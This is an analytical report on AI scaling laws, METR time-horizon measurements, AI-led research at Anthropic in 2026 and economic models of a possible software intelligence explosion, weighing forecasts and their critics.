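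Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the same relation in *Three Observations* in February 2025, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If that is right, exponential growth in resources brings only linear gains, as in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint". A logarithm and a power law with a tiny exponent are hard to tell apart. If both start with the same slope, a tenfold increase in computing raises accuracy by 12 percent under the power law and 11.5 percent under the logarithm. A thousandfold increase raises it by 41 and 35 percent.

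Under either formula, steady progress depends on multiplying the inputs. Suppose a company instead starts with one unit of computing and adds one more each year. After nine years it has ten units, which cuts the error by 11 percent. Cutting the error by another 11 percent requires 100 units, which takes another 90 years.

The millionfold figure also depends on which error a developer wants to halve. Some of the error is unavoidable, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this floor at 1.69 for the text they used, and fitted the error above it with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. When computing is limited, *Small-Scale Experiments* combines two such exponents by dividing their product by their sum. This gives about 0.15, so ten times the computing cuts the avoidable error by 30 percent, and halving that error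 takes about 90 times the computing. The total error falls more slowly, because no amount of computing can bring it below the floor. This would explain why Ord found that the 2022 results implied an even steeper rise in computing than the 2020 law.

### Small gains in error, large gains in ability

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. According to the 2020 law, each step should have reduced the loss by only about 19 percent, but users noticed a large difference each time. A small drop in loss can accompany a large improvement partly because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which can be predicted from grammar and common phrases. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a calculation, and a model with an average loss of 2 has a loss of 5 on those tokens. If it learns to do the calculation perfectly, its average loss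 falls by 0.05, or 2.5 percent.

Long tasks also magnify small improvements in accuracy per step. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.5 percent per step it succeeds 61 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. This effect can't fully explain how quickly the time horizons of leading models have grown. If mistakes per step fell only as fast as the loss, which is the average error in predicting text, ten times the computing would raise a success rate of 50 percent to just 54 percent. The models' mistakes on such tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than the loss.

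The distinction became a policy question in late 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Jared Kaplan, who had co-led the 2020 study and now worked at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

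Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that believers in scale often make together. The weak claim is that error falls as a power law of computing power, which anyone with enough computing power can test. The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the strong claim unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

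A similar distinction exists in law. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) criticises judges and lawmakers for usually taking "scale" to mean only "more", when it can also bring new kinds of effects. A few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but enough of them make the pavement unusable. People can estimate how many robots would block a pavement, but nobody had a comparable way to calculate GPT-4's abilities from GPT-3's loss.

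### Scaling by reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

By late 2024, many people in the industry thought that training ever larger models on text was no longer worthwhile. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* said it was too early to conclude that this kind of scaling was over. It also argued that industry leaders had changed their minds so abruptly that nobody should trust their forecasts. Developers had meanwhile found two other uses for computing power. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The other was letting the finished model reason for longer before it answered.

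Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from the 2020 law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures the share of problems that a model solves, testing it every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training. The results fit an S-curve in the logarithm of computing:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, B sets how steep the curve is, and C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its possible gain. For example, a model might start at 20 percent and have a ceiling of 60 percent, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 hours of chip time. It would solve 24 percent after 100 hours, 40 percent after 1,000 and 56 percent after 10,000. The next tenfold increase in computing would add only 3 or 4 points.

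A share of problems solved can never exceed 100 percent, so some levelling off is inevitable. The model may still be improving at harder problems, which would have a separate curve. A ceiling well below 100 percent is more worrying, because more computing will not help unless developers change the method or the training problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this training on two open models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, using 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but their results in other subjects rose or fell depending on the model and the test. After training, the models often solved more problems than before on the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training had concentrated them on methods they already preferred. The Qwen model used an average of 2.7 different strategies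 per question across a set of samples, down from 3.2 before training.

Reinforcement learning did more than narrow the model's choice of answers. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. On a task that the original rarely solved, the trained model succeeded more often, both on its first attempt and when allowed 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to part of a training run and used them to predict the rest. The accuracy of these predictions depended on the training problems and the subject tested, so these laws are less reliable than the 2020 law was for predicting loss.

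Longer reasoning has improved results faster than more training for the same increase in computing. OpenAI tested o1, its first reasoning model, on a difficult mathematics contest. According to its charts, using a hundred times as much computing per answer raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. But a company pays for training once and for reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Falling prices offset part of this cost. Altman estimated that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a model could use thirty times as much computing per answer about 18 months later for the same money.

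Developers could at first expand reinforcement learning with little extra computing because they used so little of it. If it takes 1 percent as much computing as the initial training on text, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached this point.

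This was a good reason in 2025 to expect slower progress, but the models of 2026 improved quickly. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came from greater spending and how much from better methods.

### Spending and physical limits

Continued scaling requires spending to keep rising. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) gives their plans for 2026.

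| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Together | Up to about $740 billion |

This is an increase of up to 80 percent in one year. If computing per dollar also grows 1.5-fold, as Genewein and colleagues report, the companies can buy about 2.7 times as much new computing as in 2025. That is less than the fourfold growth in computing for leading models, so the largest training runs would have to take up a growing share of the machines. Spending cannot grow at this rate for long either. Another four years at 80 percent would bring it to almost $8 trillion in 2030, or about 6 percent of what the world now produces in a year. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the building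 boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

Data centres' electricity use is growing more slowly still. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge*, April 2026). In November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, which is growth of about 16 percent a year. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. According to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026), the agency found that faster growth is held back by long waits for grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. It also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland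 far exceed what the local grids can support, and that companies will not build all of them.

These limits make it more likely that growth in computing power will slow than that it will stop suddenly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to go from plan to finished product. Investors facing uncertain returns on hundreds of billions of dollars will also prefer to expand in steps, checking the results of each step before starting the next.

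A slowdown in the growth of computing could affect algorithms as well as the size of models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that computing and time horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, investment in computing also leads to better algorithms. Slower growth in computing would therefore slow progress in algorithms too, so better algorithms could not simply make up for the missing chips.

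### "Bigger is better" and its critics

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, accept that scale is sometimes useful but think AI research focuses on it far too much. They show that performance levels off with size on several tasks, including outlining organs in medical images and detecting objects in photographs. For data in tables, which is what most businesses have, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster. In one study of epilepsy patients, a simple statistical method predicted seizures as well as deep learning did.

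They are right about these tasks, and a giant network is still not the sensible choice for a table of sales figures in 2026. But a curve that levels off on one test may only mean that the test has become too easy or contains errors. Such a curve is also weak evidence about open-ended work. The leading models of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics and finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, and no small, specialised model does both.

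Varoquaux and colleagues also attribute AI's improvement to companies spending more, and dispute the popular belief that it comes from cheaper computing. Figures from Genewein and colleagues support them, since spending on hardware has grown faster than computing per dollar. Varoquaux and colleagues warn that this leaves control of AI to the few companies that can afford it. Better models make this objection more serious, because those companies then control something more powerful.

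Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between computing power and performance is weakening. She notes, for example, that Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms BLOOM (176 billion) and Falcon (180 billion). She credits better training techniques that need little additional computing power.

The comparison with BLOOM shows only that parameter count is a poor measure of scale, as the 2022 correction had already implied. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while BLOOM's developers used about 366 billion, so by the 6·N·D rule the smaller model took nearly twice as much computing. The comparison with Falcon supports Hooker better. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and took about five times as much computing as Llama-3 8B, so better data and methods must account for the difference in performance.

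Her point that scaling laws reliably predict loss, but not performance on useful tasks, has also held up well. The "death" of scaling has not happened, partly because some of the alternatives she recommends, such as longer reasoning and artificial training data, also use a lot of computing. Better methods can also make scale more attractive. If a new technique achieves the same result with a third of the computing, a company can either save money or train a model that would previously have cost three times as much. The leading companies have mostly chosen the second option.

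*Limits to AI Growth* (2025) lists six barriers: diminishing returns, a shortage of data, doubtful profits, scarce energy, environmental damage and public resistance. It warns that industry may overshoot these limits and collapse instead of levelling off. To illustrate diminishing returns, it cites a 2023 estimate that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of its programs that work from 65 to 75 percent, and that even a trillion-dollar model would reach only about 91 percent. The estimate extrapolated from the methods of 2023, which later improved. By 2026, models were completing much harder programming tasks, although no company had spent close to a trillion dollars on one.

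The shortage of data is real but has proved less restrictive than it seemed. If computing grows fourfold a year, the 2022 correction implies that training data should double every year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data the "fossil fuel of AI" because there is only one internet. Models can generate more text, but that does not always help. Much of the Maltese online, for example, is poor machine translation. MacKenzie reports that Lonneke van der Plas, who works on the language, found that a model trained on all of it was worse than one trained on a careful selection. Generated data is more useful when it can be checked, as in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning relies on such checks, which may be why AI has improved so much in those subjects.

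Public resistance, the last barrier on the list, has become much stronger. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry won only one, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). Companies can build elsewhere, but this adds to the delays the International Energy Agency describes.

### A rival explanation of AI's progress

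In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho attributes AI's rapid progress to how its researchers worked rather than to scale. They shared data, shared code that others could run at once, and competed on public tests with automatic scoring, so anyone could reproduce the best result within hours and try to improve it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks observers have mistaken its effects for an approaching AI singularity.

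AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, fits both explanations. The contest relied on ImageNet, a shared collection of millions of pictures that about 49,000 online workers helped label. AlexNet's creators also used graphics chips to train a larger network than their rivals could. They concluded that faster chips and bigger datasets would improve their results further.

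Later events distinguish the two explanations better. The leading laboratories now publish much less, which should have slowed them if open exchange were the main cause of progress. University researchers still share code and data, but they have not produced models that rival the best commercial ones, because they can't afford the computing. Donoho's mechanism may still operate inside the companies, where thousands of researchers share code and run the same tests. It plausibly explains why methods improve so fast, but scale is still needed to explain who leads.

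### Belief in scale at OpenAI

The sociologist MacKenzie traces the industry's commitment to scale to a belief that came before much of the evidence. Altman has said that OpenAI's founders had an almost "religious" conviction that deep learning would keep getting better with size. The company then built a series of larger models, which provided the data for the 2020 scaling laws. MacKenzie takes the laws seriously but stresses that they are generalisations from experience and could break down. Belief in the trend also attracts the money needed to continue it, as with Moore's law.

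He thinks readers should pay more attention to the word "log" in Altman's remark, because a logarithm means diminishing returns. He suggests that companies may continue regardless because they expect the best model to win most of the market, even if it is only slightly better, or because they hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to general intelligence.

In *Three Observations*, Altman claimed that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If intelligence I is the logarithm of resources R, and value grows as e^(σI), then value equals R^σ, the same formula that Giustiziero and colleagues use for companies. If σ is above 1, each additional dollar earns more than the last, however slowly the error falls; if σ is below 1, it earns less. Value that grew super-exponentially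 with intelligence would eventually exceed R^σ for any σ, but Altman gave no figures to support his claim.

Revenue provides some evidence about whether value is rising faster than cost, as σ above 1 would require. *Limits to AI Growth* cites a 2024 estimate that the largest technology companies needed about $600 billion a year in revenue to break even on their AI data centres and were about $500 billion short. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at a combined rate of $100 billion a year. Customers clearly want the models, but the four largest builders of data centres plan to invest about seven times that amount this year. Much of the equipment they buy will serve customers for several years, and the four companies also earn money from AI themselves, so the comparison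 does not establish a loss. It also does not establish that value is rising faster than cost.

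## Measured AI progress and AI-run research, 2025 to 2026

Revenue is an indirect measure of progress because it depends on prices as well as on what the models can do. METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure ability itself, and their growth curve is the one people most often cite as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. But a steep curve isn't enough for Good's argument, which also requires AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. Researchers began to measure that in 2026.

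### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all in software and computer research. A program scores every attempt. The 66 shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take a minute to about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

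METR measured how long the tasks take by timing people who knew the field but not the particular project. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR used the successful ones to set the length of each task.

METR then runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

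### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best of the 13 models that Kwa and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it could complete about half of the tasks that take people that long. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

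In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The earlier trend of doubling every seven months would have given only about seven hours by then.

The two results do not quite match the new doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings, which over 20 months gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. Starting from 50 minutes instead gives 4.0 months. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown 47-fold, from a starting point of 34 minutes. METR fits its trend to many models, so it can differ from a trend calculated from only two. The tasks also changed, which can change a model's measured horizon.

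An earlier change of tasks shifted METR's estimates substantially. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The table shows the effect on the doubling time, in days.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
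| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row is a weak test of the revision because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models. In the other rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth, although the models are the same.

The revised tasks soon became too easy as well. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. Cotra had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she considered this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours falls within her January range, but METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the figure does not show whether her January forecast or her March view was closer.

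### Is the growth faster than exponential?

The doubling times in the table get shorter as the starting date gets later. Hyperbolic growth would produce this pattern, but so would a single change from a slow exponential to a faster one. The periods overlap, so every model released since 2024 counts in all three rows, and each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years.

Growth looks less regular when measured over periods that do not overlap. On the revised tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It doubled every 5.7 months over the first period and every 3.7 months over the second. It then reached 27 hours a year later, doubling about every five months, although the harder tasks probably make growth in this last period look slower than it was. The measurements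 are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and that uncertainty alone allows a doubling time of 2.5 to six months for the second period.

These numbers rule out some hyperbolas. One with p = 2, like von Foerster's, that passes through one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 would have reached only 1.6 hours by November 2025, when METR measured more than five. A hyperbola with a lower p is harder to rule out. In any hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero. If it fell from seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026 and kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in August 2028, and the horizon would become infinite.

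The next table compares forecasts, in hours, from this hyperbola, a steady exponential, and a piecewise curve in which the fast period ends now and the old seven-month doubling time returns. All three start from 27 hours in November 2026.

| Months later | Back to 7 months | Steady 3.6 months | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 48 | 50 |
| 6 | 49 | 86 | 105 |
| 12 | 89 | 272 | 817 |
| 18 | 160 | 864 | 62,000 |
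| 24 | 291 | 2,700 | none |

After six months, the exponential and the hyperbola differ by about 20 percent, far less than METR's margin of error for a single model. After a year they differ by a factor of three, which METR could probably detect if it tested old and new models on the same tasks and had enough long ones. Getting enough long tasks will be difficult, because a task of 817 hours takes a person about five months of full-time work, and horizons would have doubled again by the time METR had timed anyone on it.

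Knowing why the pace changed would help to choose between the curves. If horizons grew faster because developers started to train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the speed-up should be limited to such problems and should stop once developers have made full use of the method. Epoch AI looked for breaks in the trends of several measures and found faster progress in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up in a fourth, in which models cannot use external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. These results weakly favour a piecewise curve over a general acceleration.

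AI progress appears to have sped up in 2025 by more than time horizons show. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier jump between 2023 and early 2025, and most of the harder one later in 2025, in less time.

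### Software tasks, even odds and few long tasks

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart, implying that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. The chart's tasks are a narrow basis for that conclusion because they come mostly from software, need little knowledge of a wider project and have answers that a program can check.

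Kwa and colleagues anticipated this objection and scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and changing surroundings. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that unrealistic tasks lead to overestimates of the horizon but don't change its doubling time, at least within the range of messiness that METR could score automatically.

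The November 2026 update went beyond that range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but these results don't give a time horizon to compare with the 27 hours.

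Another objection is that few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR therefore also publishes an 80 percent horizon. In 2025 it was about a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon and grew at a similar rate. That ratio implies a β of about 0.86, which can be used to calculate the horizons for other success rates. The last column assumes that β has not changed.

| Success rate required | Horizon, March 2025 | Horizon, November 2026 |
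|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 4 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 seconds | 8 minutes |

The choice of success threshold does not affect the doubling time as long as β stays the same, but it greatly affects what a time horizon means for an employer. If mistakes are expensive, a model that completes day-long tasks half the time can be trusted only with tasks that take a few minutes.

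*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. An extrapolation of METR's trend put the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's records (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon from Google's (about nine minutes).

Much of this gap has a known explanation. METR's measurement of about 27 hours is for 50 percent success, so the comparable figure is nearer five hours. Kwa and colleagues also found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. If the companies' records reflect the time their experienced staff would need, five hours of a contractor's time corresponds to between 18 and 65 minutes. That is still longer than 12 minutes, but by far less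 than a factor of a hundred. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. He is right that 27 hours should not be read as the amount of work a company can hand over to a model. His claim that real-work horizons are also growing much more slowly is more damaging to the forecasts, but for OpenAI it covers only June to October 2026.

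METR accepts most readily the objection that it has too few long tasks. Its revised set of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. As models began to solve nearly all the tasks, small choices in the analysis started to affect the results. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its statistical model had cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

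ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human timings affects the estimated horizons and their doubling time. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could also distort the doubling time.

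### How much of the research AI does

Time horizons measure what models can do on set problems, but an intelligence explosion depends on what they contribute to AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to measure that contribution and applied it to Anthropic. It found that the company's model Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

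According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from none to complete autonomy. "Led" means that the AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it never worked without people.

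The growth is fast but hard to extrapolate. An exponential curve that rises from 1 to 26 percent in six months passes 100 percent within another three months. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 92 percent in February 2027. Neither is a reliable forecast, because both rest on only two points and the last tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first.

The share of research tasks that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because people have to check its output.

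METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the speed of progress more directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI.

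The estimate is fragile, since other reasonable ways to analyse the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80 percent figure. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

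Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the shape of the curve depends on which models it includes. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the rate itself appears to have risen. Someone who sees only the public models may therefore miss an acceleration or notice it late.

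The result surprised people who had modeled this feedback. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast because of AI (80 percent of the extra 0.9, added to 1). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by November. They now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their several methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But METR's estimate influenced their views more than anything else did, so if that estimate is wrong, agreement between the methods does little to show that the forecasts are right.

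### Choosing experiments and judging results

Research taste is the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models and human experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the models of that time were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

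For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Epoch staff gave six recent models tasks from their own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

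The two studies are compatible. TasteVal measures how much computing power it takes to get a good result on a problem somebody has already defined, while Epoch also judged whether the finished work was original and useful. An AI system could be an excellent experimenter and still need people to tell it what is worth investigating. METR's finding that AI-designed evaluations were useless supports this possibility.

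Epoch's results also cast doubt on two of the measures of AI-run research. The models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about a 26 percent figure based on Claude's ratings of Claude. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's benchmark index. Models with the same index score can evidently differ considerably in useful work, so a doubling in how fast the score rises does not necessarily mean that useful ability is growing twice as fast.

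### The returns parameter

Even if AI did all AI research, progress would accelerate only if better AI sped up the work by more than the remaining problems slowed it down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this condition as one number, r, for a world in which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. "Software" here includes the algorithms and training methods that determine how much the chips can achieve.

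The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If S is the quality of software and E is the total effort, then S is proportional to E^r. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster ones, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = c·S, and therefore dE/dt ∝ E^r

This is the general growth equation with p = r, so growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1 and slower than exponential if it is below 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

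| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months |

The estimates of r are not precise enough to choose between these rows. Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software improvement in areas such as image recognition with the growth in research effort, and judged that r could well be above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They assumed that r would fall as software approached its limits, so nothing in their model becomes infinite. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that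 it would fit in more than ten.

For comparison, each doubling in Moore's law took 15 percent more effort than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 5. But chips did not design their successors, so the feedback that r describes was mostly absent.

A value of r measured in the past may not hold later, and small errors matter near the threshold. If r is 0.9, each doubling takes 8 percent longer than the last, which leads to a gradual slowdown. If r is 1.1, each doubling takes 6 percent less time, which leads to an explosion. A few years of data would hardly distinguish the two. Genewein and colleagues make the same point more generally. They describe AI progress as a race between accelerating and decelerating exponentials, in which the small difference between the growth rates decides the outcome but is hard to measure near the start.

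### Computing power as a bottleneck

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a hundred times as many AI researchers would share the same computing power, and most would be waiting to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists again measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research becomes about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, it becomes ten times as fast, and with 0.5, only about twice as fast. In the last case, research could never become more than twice as fast, however many researchers were added.

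The bottleneck also raises the threshold for an explosion. With an elasticity of 1 and equal importance, a hundredfold increase in researchers counts as only a tenfold increase in research. This halves the exponent, so an r of 1.2 works like an r of 0.6 and growth slows down. An explosion would require an r above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model found that the two can replace each other fairly easily. A second model, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the leading AI models, found the opposite. The data cover only four companies, all of which increased spending on staff and chips at the same time, so the answer unsurprisingly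 depends on the assumptions.

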